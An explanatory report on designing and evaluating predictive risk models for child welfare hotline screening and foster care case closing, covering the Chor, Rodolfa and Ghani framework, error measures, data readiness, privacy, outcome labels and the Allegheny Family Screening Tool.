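# Designing predictive risk models for child welfare hotline screening and case closing

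## Hotline screening, case closing and the three-phase framework

Public child welfare agencies in the United States take reports of child abuse and neglect, investigate some of them, and look after children whom a court removes from home. A predictive risk model is a statistical model that uses an agency's records to estimate the chance of a later event, such as a removal. Since 2016 a few agencies have given these estimates to staff, mostly at the start of a case. The first decision in a case is hotline screening, when staff decide whether to open an investigation or other agency response after a report of suspected abuse or neglect. The last decision is case closing, when the agency ends its involvement with a child. *A Conceptual Framework for Using Machine Learning to Support Child Welfare Decisions* (Chor, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2022) proposed a single procedure, in three phases and seven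 steps, for building models that support decisions like these.

### From the first call to the closed case

A case usually starts when someone, such as a neighbor or teacher, calls the 24-hour abuse hotline. An intake worker then either screens the report in (accepts it for an agency response) or screens it out (closes it without one). The response may be an investigation or what agencies call an alternative response, such as a referral to community services, which ends without a finding about whether abuse took place.

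If there is an investigation, the investigator decides whether the evidence supports, or "substantiates", the report. A court can then remove the child from home and give the agency legal custody. The agency chooses a placement, such as a foster home or a residential facility, and reviews the child's situation until the child can leave for a permanent home, which might be with the family, adoptive parents or a guardian. In Chor and colleagues' framework, case closing is this exit from foster care.

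Far fewer children reach each stage than the one before. The latest edition of the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment*, the annual federal count, came out on January 16, 2026 and covers the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2024. According to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024 did abuse and neglect really decline* (2026), a blog analysis of that edition, agencies received about 4.365 million reports, or 59.3 for every 1,000 children, and screened in 47.1 percent of them. Some 2.06 million reports led to an investigation or an alternative response. Investigators found 532,228 children to be victims. (Readers who go to the federal tables should know that an incoming report is a "referral" there, and becomes a "report" only once an agency has screened it in.)

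These totals are imprecise. A few states cannot count the reports they screen out, so the Children's Bureau estimates them. States also differ in what they count. Hawaii recorded 19.2 reports per 1,000 children and Vermont 169.1, partly because Vermont's hotline also takes calls about truancy and delinquency. Pennsylvania leaves out its "general protective services" reports, which concern less serious neglect. It had 176,496 of these in 2024, compared with 41,070 of the kind it submits. Much of the published evidence on hotline models comes from Pennsylvania's general protective services reports.

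The share of reports screened in was 57.6 percent in 2017 and has fallen every year since, although the number of reports in 2024 was close to its level before the pandemic. Some of the states with larger drops credited centralized intake, new screening tools, or a more structured way of deciding whether a report qualifies. Child Welfare Monitor, a critic of the trend, also blames a political climate that favors less intervention in families. Whatever the causes, a ten-point fall in seven years means that agency policy has a good deal of influence on which reports are screened in.

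An intake worker can make two kinds of mistake when deciding whether to screen in a report. If the worker screens out a report about a child in real danger, nobody from the agency visits, and the child may suffer harm that an investigation could have prevented. If the worker screens in an inaccurate report, a family goes through an intrusive and stigmatizing investigation, and an investigator loses hours that another child needed. Of the children who received an investigation or alternative response in fiscal 2024, 15.8 percent were found to be victims and 56.2 percent had a finding of "unsubstantiated". The second figure gives some idea of how many families go through the process without any official finding against them, but it isn't the share of investigations that were pointless, since an investigator can fail to find proof of something that did happen.

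Chor and colleagues label the two errors in case closing "too early" and "too late". Closing too early sends a child out of care while the family still needs support. The child may be harmed again and may return to care, which is called re-entry. Closing too late keeps a child in temporary custody after a permanent home is ready. Late closings are harder to count than early ones, which often appear in the records as re-entries.

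Hotline screening and case closing differ in how much the agency knows and how often it makes decisions. The agency knows least about a child at the hotline, and almost nothing if it has never heard of the family before, yet it must decide then whether to investigate. By the time of closing, it has a full record of the child's stay in care. Caseworkers review cases for closing about once a month, whereas intake staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, make more than 80 screening decisions a day, according to *Predictive Risk Algorithms* (2024), a research summary from the county's Department of Human Services.

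### Judgment, checklists and predictive models

Until 2016, Allegheny's intake workers screened calls without a predictive tool, using only the caller's account and the county's records. They had to review the relevant records before deciding, but there were more than they could read and make sense of in the time available, and different workers reached different decisions. Allegheny County DHS reports that they screened in nearly half of the lowest-risk cases and screened out a quarter of the highest-risk ones. "Risk" here presumably means the score that the county's later model would have assigned. If so, the figures measure how much the workers and the model disagreed, which is only indirect evidence of how often the workers were wrong.

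Most agencies have tried to structure workers' judgment with a form. The worker answers a fixed list of questions about the family, each answer carries a preset weight, and the total determines the family's risk class. The best-known set of such tools is Structured Decision Making (SDM). About two thirds of states use some version of its risk tool, and most of the others have their own structured checklist. A form gets every worker to ask about the same things. But according to the county, it has to be short, some of its questions call for subjective answers, and busy workers fill it in incorrectly. Agencies also rarely check that the weights suit their own population.

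In *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), an issue brief that promotes predictive models, the federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF) says more bluntly that the questions and weights of manual tools have "minimal predictive accuracy".

A predictive risk model also attaches weights to facts about a family, but the weights come from data. Analysts start with several years of past reports. For each report, they gather the predictors, which are information the agency had at the time of the decision, such as the number of earlier reports or the date of the last investigation. They also record the outcome label, which is whether a chosen event followed, coded yes or no. A machine-learning method, which finds patterns in data without anyone specifying them first, then works out how to combine the predictors to separate the yes cases from the no cases. When a new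 report comes in, the model uses that family's predictors to estimate the chance of the event. The agency can show staff this estimate or a score based on it, and it can set a threshold above which it treats a case as high risk.

Unlike a checklist, a predictive risk model doesn't require anyone to fill in a form, because the predictors are already in the agency's databases. It can use hundreds of predictors instead of a dozen or so, and an agency can fit the weights to its own families. But nothing outside the recorded data can affect the score, no matter how important the details in the caller's account are.

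The best-documented model in use is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county has run since August 2016. Allegheny County DHS's page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it as the first of its kind in child welfare. The tool scores a report from 1 to 20 based on the estimated chance that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. Call screeners weigh that score alongside everything else they have learned.

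The most direct comparison of a predictive model with a risk assessment form comes from California. Researchers at the University of Southern California built a trial model from child protection records alone and tested it against the SDM family risk assessment, the form the state already used. They compared the 7 percent of children whom the model rated at highest risk with a group of the same size whom SDM rated at very high risk. In the model's group, 74.9 percent went into foster care, compared with 50.3 percent in the SDM group. The model's group also had higher rates of three or more further reports (29.5 percent against 12.7 percent) and of a substantiated allegation (33.0 percent against 12.8 percent).

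These gaps are large, but they call for some caution. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, the first author of the California study, was on the team that built the Allegheny tool, and the county that summarizes the study has an interest in defending its own model. Entry into foster care also depends partly on the agency's decisions, so a model that predicts it well may partly be predicting the agency's behavior. The gap in further reports is harder to explain this way, because those reports often come from teachers, neighbors and other people outside the agency. The model seems to have ranked children better than the form did, but only a trial with real screeners can show whether a better ranking leads to better decisions.

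### Counting the errors

Arguments about these models depend on a few ways of counting mistakes, which an example can define. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 reports, and the event the model is meant to predict happens in 100 of them. The model flags 200 reports as high risk, and 60 of those flags are correct.

| | Event happens | Event does not happen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 140 | 200 |
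| Not flagged | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases in which the event happens (60 out of 200, or 30 percent). Recall is the share of cases with the event that the model flagged (60 out of 100, or 60 percent). The false negative rate is the remaining share of cases with the event, which the model missed (40 out of 100, or 40 percent). The false positive rate is the share of cases without the event that the model flagged (140 out of 900, or about 16 percent).

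The model's precision of 30 percent is three times what chance would achieve, though it sounds poor because seven out of ten flags are wrong. Flagging 200 reports at random would catch only about 20 of the 100 events, a precision of 10 percent. The false positive rate of 16 percent can sound modest, but it represents 140 families, more than twice as many as the model flagged correctly. When an event is uncommon, even a small error rate among the many cases without it produces a lot of wrong flags.

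Accuracy, the share of cases that the model gets right, is the simplest measure, but it is close to useless here. This model is right in 820 of 1,000 cases (60 correct flags and 760 correct passes). A model that never flagged anybody would be right in 900 and would miss every child it was meant to find. Chor and colleagues warn against textbook measures for this sort of reason, and want the measure to match how the agency will use the score. If the agency has places for 100 children in a program, the relevant measure is precision among the 100 highest scores. The model that does best on that measure may not be the best one for picking 500.

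Lowering the threshold reduces missed events but increases wrong flags. If the agency lowers it until the model flags 400 reports and catches 80 of the 100 events, recall rises to 80 percent, but precision falls to 20 percent and 320 families are wrongly flagged. Which of the two settings is better depends on what happens to a family after a flag, how bad it is to miss a child, and how many investigators are available, so an agency can't determine it by calculation.

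The same table works for case closing, with 1,000 children who are about to leave care and re-entry as the event. A flag then means that the agency should reconsider before closing the case. The 140 wrong flags are children who might stay in care longer than necessary, and the 40 misses are children who go home and later re-enter care. In both settings, the example assumes that the agency eventually learns what would have happened in all 1,000 cases regardless of what it decided, which real agencies never fully do.

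### The framework and its appendix

When they published the framework, Chor worked at Chapin Hall, a research center at the University of Chicago, and Rodolfa and Ghani worked at Carnegie Mellon University. They criticize agencies for tending to adopt algorithms one decision at a time, often under pressure from a lawsuit or a new law, and rarely with an overall plan. They also argue that a model has to fit a specific population, outcome, time span and action, as well as the number of families the agency can act on, so they reject general-purpose models that an agency could buy and use as is.

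Phase I is about the problem. In step 1, the agency names the decision it wants to improve, who makes it and how often, whom it affects, and what should get better as a result. In step 2, it checks whether it has adequate data at the time of the decision.

In Phase II, developers turn this into a model. In step 3 they define what one row of data represents, what the outcome label is and what output staff will receive. In step 4 they choose predictors, split the records by date so that they can train models on earlier cases and test them on later ones, agree on how to measure performance, and draw up a wide range of candidate models. In step 5 they compare the candidates, partly by asking experienced workers whether the results make sense.

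Phase III introduces the chosen model into the agency. Step 6 is a field trial followed by deployment, and step 7 is maintenance and monitoring for as long as the model stays in use. Every phase also includes discussing ethics and consulting the staff and families the model will affect.

Chor and colleagues' proposal is conceptual. They drew on their experience of building such systems for public bodies, but they trained no model for the paper and tested nothing in an agency. Their one extended example concerns foster placement disruption, in which children have to move from one foster home to another, rather than hotline screening or case closing. Each month, the model lists the 100 children most likely to move within six months, and caseworkers use the list to refer children to a program that helps keep placements stable.

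That use of a score carries much lower stakes than hotline screening. A wrong flag in the example uses up a place in a support program and perhaps brings the foster parents some unwelcome attention, whereas one at the hotline can send an investigator to a family's home. The order of the steps carries over to the hotline fairly easily, but the choices made in the example need to be justified again.

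The two decisions do appear in the paper's appendix, in a table that runs through the steps for each of them in brief notes. The main entries are these:

| | Hotline screening | Case closing |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides, and when | Intake staff, as reports come in | Caseworkers, at monthly case reviews |
| Harms to reduce | Harm to children after a wrong screen-out; intrusion and stigma after a wrong screen-in; wasted investigation time | Harm to children from closing too early or too late |
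| One row of data | A hotline report, at the time of the report | A child in care, on the first day of a month |
| Outcome label | For a screened-in report, substantiation within three months; for a screened-out report, another report within three months | Re-entry within a year of closing |
| What staff receive | A risk score and a recommendation on whether to investigate | A monthly risk score and a recommendation on whether to close |
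| Main accuracy measure | Precision at the threshold, for substantiated investigations | Precision at the threshold, for re-entry |

In both columns the model recommends a decision as well as giving a score, which is more than the Allegheny tool does for most reports. The evidence is stronger for the hotline column than for the closing column, although the table makes them look equally well supported. Hotline models have been in use for a decade and have had several evaluations. Far less has been published on closing models, so most claims about them have to rest on the framework itself and on research into related decisions.

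### Adoption in 2026

Ten years after Allegheny started, only a handful of agencies use predictive risk models, according to StateScoop's December 2025 article *Why don’t more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* That month, 21 state and local agencies attended a federal roundtable, and only four of the states represented had counties that used the models. Erin Dalton, who directs Allegheny's Department of Human Services, told StateScoop that other places hold back because they fear their data are too poor. Dalton thinks the links between agencies' data systems matter more.

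Safe and Stable Futures, an advocacy organization that favors the models, lists models in Allegheny and Northampton counties in Pennsylvania; Arapahoe, Douglas and Larimer counties in Colorado; Los Angeles County; and Idaho, which runs one statewide. The Los Angeles model helps supervisors oversee open investigations and has no part in hotline screening. None of the listed models was built for closing cases.

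The federal government now strongly promotes wider use of predictive models. ACF's issue brief, dated March 5, 2026, draws on the roundtable of December 2025. When ACF (2026) announced a grant program on May 28, it dated both a year too early, to March 2025 and December 2024. In the brief, ACF describes predictive models as more accurate than manual tools and less work for staff, and says trials point to possible gains in child safety. Its list of uses includes hotline screening, supervising investigations, monitoring children at home, staffing and recruiting foster parents, but not case closing.

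The grant program is worth $6 million. The Children's Bureau's *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026) limits applications to state, territorial and tribal child welfare agencies, offers awards of $400,000 to $600,000 over three years, and requires each project to include a plan for monitoring its model. The first project area the bureau wanted to see is more accurate and consistent decisions at hotline intake. The document mentions re-entry only in its background section, as one of several problems that predictive methods might help with.

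OFA Peer TA's *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions* (2026), a federal notice of August 13, names the recipients: the District of Columbia, Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. The awards will not necessarily produce ten new hotline models, because the Children's Bureau also allows projects on staff workloads, foster home recruitment and matching children with placements.

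The Indiana Department of Child Services' press release *DCS to receive grant from ACF* (2026) describes predictive risk models in broad terms and gives September 30 as the start date. By December the project had narrowed. According to Focal News' *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (2026), the state is developing an algorithm to match children in foster care with suitable families. Nebraska's plan is closer to case closing. Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare* (2026) describes a platform that will inform decisions about reunification as well as intervention and placement. The state plans to build and maintain it with its own staff.

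## Choosing the decision and checking the data

In Phase I, before any modeling, Chor and colleagues have the agency answer five questions about the decision it wants to improve. The answers for hotline screening differ a good deal from those for case closing.

| Question | Hotline screening | Case closing |
|---|---|---|
| What is the decision? | Whether to open an investigation or other response to a report | Whether a child can leave foster care now |
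| What should improve? | More children in danger get a visit, and fewer families go through a needless investigation | Fewer children return to care, and fewer wait in care after a permanent home is ready |
| When does it arise? | At any hour, whenever a report comes in | At each monthly review of the case |
| Who makes it? | Intake staff, sometimes with a supervisor | The caseworker, often subject to a court's approval |
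| Whom does it affect? | The reported child, siblings, parents, and the investigator who takes the case | The child, the parents or new guardians, the foster family and the caseworker |

The model's purpose and the moment of prediction have to be specific enough to measure. Chor and colleagues reject helping staff to "do a better job" as too vague a purpose, and "any time before a child enters or exits" the system as too broad a moment. At the hotline, the moment is when the report comes in. Closing is harder to date, because a caseworker and a family may discuss a return home for months. If the agency uses the monthly review, it has to record the reviews that left a case open as well as those that closed one, or its data will cover only the children who left the system.

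Agencies also tend to want several improvements at once. When ACF announced its 2026 grants, it hoped predictive tools would identify low-risk families whom agencies can safely divert from the system and flag high-risk cases for immediate attention. One score can rank families for both uses, but each use needs its own threshold, and the agency should say in advance how many wrong flags it would accept to avoid one wrong diversion.

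Where a judge must approve a child's return home at case closing, the caseworker only makes a recommendation. A score that changes the recommendation may change nothing for the child if the judge rules on other grounds. The agency also needs to know early whether the judge and the parents' lawyer will see the score.

### Capacity

A score is useful only if the agency can act on it. Chor and colleagues therefore ask how quickly investigators can take on a screened-in report, and whether any prevention services exist for families whose reports the agency screens out.

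Suppose a county receives 1,000 reports a month and has 30 investigators who can each take 12 new cases a month. It can properly investigate 360 reports. If it screens in 450, 90 families a month wait or get a rushed visit. A model might help the county better choose which 360 reports to investigate, but if the threshold still screens in 450, the backlog will grow as fast as before.

Hotline reports arrive continuously, which makes this harder to manage. In Chor and colleagues' foster placement example, the agency can limit its monthly list to exactly 100 names because it scores everyone on the same day. Intake staff have to decide on each report before the month's later ones arrive, so they need a fixed threshold. The agency has to set it from past data and an estimate of how many reports will come in, and that number can rise and fall during the year. In Jefferson County, Kentucky, educators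 made 23.8 percent of the 19,372 reports in fiscal 2024, according to Kentucky Youth Advocates' *Understanding Overreporting in Public Schools* (2025). In such a county, a threshold that works in July, when schools are closed, may give investigators more cases than they can handle in October.

At closing, capacity mostly means aftercare, such as home visits, drug treatment, or help with housing, that might keep a family together after the child returns. If these services exist, a caseworker who sees a high re-entry score can arrange them before closing the case. If they don't, the caseworker can do little about a high score except keep the child in care longer.

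Teixeira and Boyas (2017), in *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare*, reported on interviews with twelve agencies, vendors and researchers for the federal health department. Agency staff already worried that without services to reduce the risk, scores would make workers more cautious and foster care caseloads would rise. This was a prediction, since none of the agencies would yet comment on the effects of their own models.

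Capacity can itself be hard to count. Blagg notes in *AI in Child Welfare Workforce Development and Analytics* that information about staff is often spread across personnel, training and case management systems, and has quality problems that make it less useful to managers. For scoping, a manual count of the investigators actually taking cases would probably be enough.

### When a model is the wrong remedy

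Teixeira and Boyas found that agencies usually adopted models that predict severe harm after a tragedy attracted media attention. Some of the people they interviewed thought that more common problems were better suited to prediction than child deaths. Kentucky is under this kind of pressure now, and its situation shows why an agency should work out what is going wrong before it chooses a remedy.

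Kentucky screens out about half of the reports it receives, and every year dozens of children with earlier screened-out reports die or nearly die (Ladd, 2026, *Kentucky kids are dying even after officials learn they’re at risk*). *Kentucky’s Children* (2026), a fact sheet from the Child Welfare League of America, gives 91,234 reports for 2024, of which the state screened in 44,353, leaving nearly 47,000 screened out. Suppose that 50 of these concerned a child who later died or nearly died, and that a risk model could find half of those children by flagging the riskiest 5 percent of screened-out reports. It would flag about 94 reports for every such child it found. The state might still think that worthwhile, but it would have to carry out about 2,300 more investigations a year.

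Kentucky Youth Advocates see overreporting as the problem. In Jefferson County, only 24.7 percent of reports met the state's criteria for acceptance. On this view, the main task is to reduce the number of unsuitable calls, which a model that ranks calls can't do.

In December 2025 a legislative committee asked its staff to describe how Kentucky screens maltreatment reports and to compile figures on what happens to them. The Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky* was adopted in response on October 8, 2026. It starts with the statute and regulations, then follows a maltreatment report through pre-screening, automatic screen-outs, a preliminary decision, consultation and a final decision. It also covers three common critiques: that the screening criteria are narrower than the statute, that staff do not link repeated reports, and that neglect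 screening fails to distinguish neglect from poverty.

Each critique, if correct, requires a different fix. If the criteria are too narrow, the state has to rewrite them, because a high risk score doesn't make a report eligible for investigation. If nobody links repeated reports, the state needs better record matching and a display that shows workers the earlier calls. It would need the same matching to build a model, since the number of earlier reports is a standard predictor. If staff mistake poverty for neglect, families need money or services, and a model trained on those past decisions could repeat the mistake.

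Kentucky already has Structured Decision Making tools but had not finished evaluating them when the Kentucky Legislative Oversight and Investigations Committee (2024) looked at child removals. The committee's staff recommended that the state review every case in which a supervisor had overridden a tool's recommendation. Overrides are a reason to replace the tool only if its advice is bad, and such a review is an easy way to find out whether it is or whether supervisors are rejecting good advice.

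The same reasoning applies to closing cases. If most children who re-enter care have parents on a waiting list for drug treatment, caseworkers will learn nothing new from a monthly list of high-risk children, and the money would be better spent on treatment places.

An agency can also use predictive methods without giving its staff scores for individual families. Mathematica's *Predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) describes a policy planning project in Arizona that modeled how different responses to reports might affect children. The state used the project to direct prevention work toward substance-exposed newborns and families with domestic violence. Mathematica sells this kind of work, so its account is partly an advertisement, but Chor and colleagues also advise starting from the decision rather than the model.

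*Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022), a qualitative study with people the system affects, goes further by arguing against the current predictive models altogether and for working with affected communities on alternatives. Better data would not answer that objection, so an agency should consider it before spending money on a model.

Drake, Jonson-Reid and colleagues (2020), in *A Practical Framework for Considering the Use of Predictive Risk Modeling*, discuss misgivings about predicting human behavior and offer their own framework. Chor and colleagues cite the paper for the point that agencies usually adopt a model to be more accurate than existing practice. An agency with that aim should therefore measure how well its staff and current tools perform before it commits to a model, a step Chor and colleagues mostly leave until Phase II. Without that baseline,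 the agency can't know whether there is much to gain.

They also cite Drake and colleagues on the need for transparency, since outsiders can't criticize or correct a model if they can't see how it works. This is also worth settling in Phase I, while the agency can still reject a vendor that keeps its method secret. Illinois used a model from such a vendor and later dropped it for poor performance.

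### Whether the records are ready

If the decision looks suitable, the agency checks its data. The records must exist when the decision is made, link across systems, be up to date and be lawful to use. Chor and colleagues add that they should be machine-readable, with few errors or gaps.

An agency can check the timing by taking a few hundred past reports and trying to reconstruct what the database held when each call came in. This often turns up fields that staff overwrite. If the database keeps only the latest result of a clinical assessment, nobody can tell what the result was two years ago, and the agency can't safely train a model on that field.

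Linking records means recognizing that the mother in today's report is the same person as the teenager in a foster care file from 2012, despite a new surname and a mistyped birthday. Missing a match hides relevant history, but a false match is arguably worse because it puts a stranger's history into a family's score.

How current the data must be depends on the decision. A hotline model needs yesterday's report and last week's investigation within minutes of the call. A model for monthly case reviews can use data that the agency refreshes overnight or even weekly.

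Many agencies would struggle to meet the hotline's requirements. In its March 2026 brief, ACF presented models as a way to use data already in case management systems. Three months later, ACF's head, Alex Adams, and his colleagues reported in *Child Welfare Technology System Implementation Shows Minimal Progress* (Adams, Inman and colleagues, 2026) that in many states these data are fragmented and hard to access in real time. Since 2016, states and the federal government have claimed more than $2.2 billion for modernizing these systems, but 85 percent of it went to maintaining older ones. Of 41 projects to build new systems, only about 10 percent were fully operational in February 2026.

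That figure somewhat overstates the problem, because a system counts as fully operational only when every planned function works statewide, and several states have gone live without meeting that standard. Still, Idaho, the first state to finish its new system, also runs a statewide hotline model, which is probably not a coincidence. Nebraska won a federal grant to build a predictive platform but had no active modernization project of this type. The Children's Bureau does require grant recipients to describe their readiness, including their access to data and their staff's familiarity with the agency's systems.

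### Thin records and rich ones

When the agency has no record of a reported child, it can look for records on the parents and siblings. *Using family network data in child protection services*, a 2019 proof of concept, tested this for the decision at first contact. Social workers already use what they know about a family's relationships, but inconsistently, depending on what they can find in time. The study turned that information into a small set of predictors to show that such data have value, but did not produce a tool ready for use.

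*Predictive risk modeling for child maltreatment detection and enhanced decision-making*, a Danish study, used machine learning to predict which reported children the authorities would remove from home. Given one child who was later removed and one who wasn't, the best model ranked the removed child higher more than 87 percent of the time. Models with only a limited set of predictors also did well, which offers some reassurance about short records. An American county may not get the same result, because its records may be less complete and harder to link. Like the California study, the Danish study predicted an outcome that the authorities partly control.

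A child leaving foster care has a long record, so developers can measure change over time as well as totals. In their placement example, Chor and colleagues suggest counting a child's moves over the past 1, 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, which would distinguish a child who has settled down from one whose placements have begun to fail.

But even a long record mostly describes the child's life in care, while re-entry depends heavily on the home the child returns to. For the closing decision, the agency should check whether its database records the parents' progress in treatment, their housing and how visits went in a usable form, or whether these details are only in free-text notes and court papers. A closing model also has fewer cases to learn from. A state may receive tens of thousands of reports a year but close only a few thousand foster care cases, and a small county may close a few dozen.

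### Privacy and outside records

Agencies with sparse records of their own are more tempted to add data from other sources, such as Medicaid claims, jail bookings, welfare benefits and school attendance. The law differs for each. For instance, federal law restricts the use of Medicaid enrollees' information to purposes directly connected with running Medicaid, and a state's lawyers may disagree about what that allows. When an agency has legal custody of a child, schools can give it the child's education records without asking the parents. This helps with decisions about closing a case but not with screening a first report to the hotline.

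Every agency that spoke to Teixeira and Boyas named getting and cleaning data as the hardest part of the work. Some obstacles to sharing data were legal limits, and others came from overcautious readings of the law. They suggested that the federal government write template data-sharing agreements for agencies to adapt.

In Chor and colleagues' example, an outside developer works on records without names, inside a secure computing environment that controls and logs access. A data use agreement sets out each partner's duties and what happens after a breach. These protections fit development better than daily use, because a hotline score must be linked to a named child. The agency therefore needs a separate legal basis and separate controls to run the model on identifiable records.

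A harder question is whether an agency should use outside records that it can lawfully obtain. These records may reveal a danger that the child welfare file doesn't, such as a parent's recent overdose. But Medicaid and benefits data cover families who rely on public programs, so a poorer parent's addiction treatment could raise the family's score, while treatment that a parent pays for privately wouldn't appear in the data. Parents who learn of this may avoid treatment. Criminal justice records have a similar flaw, since they partly reflect where the police patrol. Chor and colleagues warn that heavy policing can also increase hotline calls from a neighborhood even if there isn't more abuse there.

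The purpose for which data are used also matters. *Comparison of Machine Learning Algorithms Identifying Children at Increased Risk* (2025) describes models built to find Medicaid-insured children in two Ohio counties who were at risk of placement outside the home. The work was part of a federally funded care program and aimed to help families before they had any contact with child welfare. A parent might accept that use of medical data and still object to a hotline worker using the same data to decide whether to send an investigator.

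Even the agency's own files raise this problem. In Kentucky, a screened-out report still creates a file on the parent, and Kentucky Youth Advocates point out that the agency can use that information against the parent if another report follows. The critics who want the state to link repeated reports want it to use these same files more. Both have a point, because a string of screened-out calls may mean that workers keep missing something, or that one neighbor keeps calling. An agency that uses such calls as a predictor should decide how long to count them, and remove those that state law requires it to expunge.

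The Danish result suggests that the agency can start with a trial model built from its own records, then add one outside source at a time and measure how much each improves predictions on later cases. If Medicaid data barely change which families the model flags, the agency can leave them out and avoid the dispute.

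## Defining the outcome the model predicts

Once an agency has chosen a decision and checked its records, developers arrange the records in a table to train the model. Each row records one time staff faced the decision. Most columns hold predictors, and the last holds the outcome label, which is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. The model will rank families by their chance of that outcome, even if the agency cares about something else.

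### Rows and labels

For hotline screening, Chor and colleagues use one row of data for each child in each report, with only what the agency knew when the report came in. A report that names three siblings becomes three rows, and a child named in two reports appears twice. Allegheny County DHS had 82,211 rows for 46,507 children in the data behind version 2 of its tool. Staff make one decision for the whole report, so the county scores every child and shows only the highest score. A family with five children therefore has more chances of a high score than a family with one.

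For case closing, each row represents a child in care on the first day of a given month. A child who stays in care for 18 months contributes about 18 rows, each describing the case on the first day of its month.

The framework's labels cover three months for substantiation of a screened-in report or for another report after a screen-out, and a year for re-entry. Chor and colleagues think short-term outcomes may be easier for staff to act on, and a short window also lets developers train on recent cases. But a three-month window misses slow investigations and families whose next crisis comes later. Allegheny uses two years, which catches more events but means the newest training cases are at least two years old.

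The appendix lists two hotline labels but only one risk score. If the labels were combined in one column, the score would depend on how often staff screen reports in. For example, a type of family might have a 20 percent chance of substantiation if staff screen the report in, and a 40 percent chance of another report if they screen it out. If staff screen in three quarters of these reports, 25 percent of the rows will have a 1. If they screen in only one quarter, 35 percent will, and the model would give the same families a higher score. Two separate models, one for each decision, would avoid this.

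### What each label measures

No database records maltreatment itself. Chor and colleagues describe the available labels as proxies for a truth that nobody observes directly. Each label depends on somebody noticing a problem and acting on it.

| Possible hotline label | Whose action puts it on record | Can it follow a screen-out? |
|---|---|---|
| Substantiation | An investigator | Only if staff screen in a later report |
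| Another report | A neighbor, teacher, relative or other caller | Yes |
| Removal from home | The agency and a judge | Only if staff screen in a later report |
| Injury in hospital records | Whoever takes the child to hospital, and the staff who record the cause | Yes |

Of these outcomes, substantiation comes closest to an official finding on whether the report was true, but an unsubstantiated report isn't necessarily false. Earlier research cited in *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity*, a 2026 paper on detecting abuse from insurance records, found that unsubstantiated reports strongly predict later substantiated investigations, fatal injuries and emergency visits. Training data that labels every unsubstantiated report as 0 will therefore count some children in danger as safe.

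A repeat hotline report is easy to count, and the agency can observe it whatever staff decided. But it partly measures how many people are watching the family and how willing they are to call. Parents in a custody dispute may report each other repeatedly, while a toddler whom nobody outside the home sees may never be reported again.

Removal is rarer and more serious. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, explain that Allegheny chose it partly for its severity and partly because it depends less on one worker's quirks. They also point out that many children at risk can stay at home safely if the family gets help, and that these children are labeled 0. If screeners focused on likely removals, these children could miss out on help, and families could come to see the agency as an adversary that visits mainly to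 take children away.

The child welfare agency doesn't decide whether a hospital-recorded injury happens, which is an advantage, but such injuries are a poor stand-in for maltreatment. Of 260,294 hospital admissions of children under five in England for a fracture or a head or neck injury, only 3.2 percent had a code related to maltreatment (Lee, Gonzalez-Izquierdo and Gilbert, 2012, *Risk of Maltreatment-Related Injury*). In *Prevalence of Injuries Among Medicaid Enrolled Infants*, 70 percent of the children studied had no documented injury before a doctor diagnosed maltreatment. Injury is probably more useful for checking a finished model than for training one.

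### Allegheny's change of target

Version 1 of the Allegheny tool, in use until November 2018, combined two models. One predicted removal within two years. The other predicted whether a child whose report had been screened out would be reported again within two years. Screeners saw a single number, the highest score that any child on the report received from either model. A score of 15 could therefore mean a high chance of removal or of another report, and the screener couldn't tell which.

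Allegheny County DHS dropped the model that predicted further reports from version 2 and gave several reasons. High scores could reflect custody disputes and other situations that produce frequent calls about the same issue. Screening staff were less convinced that the high-scoring cases needed an investigation. Black children were more overrepresented in reports than at any later stage, and a model of future reports tended to carry that imbalance into its scores, which was a fairness problem. A comparison with hospital records also suggested that these scores added nothing to the removal scores.

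These are good reasons, but the change also limited what the score estimates. Another report can directly follow a screen-out, but removal normally can't. The developers therefore trained version 2 on the 45,801 rows in which staff had screened the child in, and set aside the other 36,410. The resulting score estimates how likely removal is if the agency investigates, but not what will happen if it doesn't, which a screener also needs to know.

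The county's descriptions of the score have become less exact. Allegheny County's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) describes it as the likelihood of a later foster care placement. The current Allegheny County DHS page describes it as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years" and doesn't mention a new label. Harm and placement overlap, but a screener who confuses them will misread the score in both directions, because some harmed children stay at home and some placements turn out to have been unnecessary.

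### Checking the score against injuries

To check whether the score predicted more than the agency's own behavior, the developers linked the county's reports to records from UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which most children in the county use. They compared children with a high-risk report (a score above 17 and a child aged 16 or younger) with the rest, and counted hospital visits after the report. The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no difference between the groups and 1.73 means the odds of a visit were 73 percent higher in the high-risk group.

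| Hospital visit for | All children | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The first three rows are evidence that the score tracks something outside the agency's own decisions. The developers included cancer as a placebo test because maltreatment doesn't cause it. A link between cancer and the score would suggest that the score reflected something else, such as how often families use the hospital. The overall link was weak, and the county concluded from this that the tool identifies only children at risk of abuse-related injuries.

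That conclusion is too strong, because among children who aren't Black, the odds ratio for cancer was 1.68 (95 percent confidence interval 1.16 to 2.43), slightly above the odds ratio for abusive injury. Cancer is rare and the estimate is imprecise, but the placebo test did find an association in this group. The score was also more closely linked to injuries in general than to abusive ones. It seems to identify children who have more health emergencies of several kinds, some of which are related to maltreatment.

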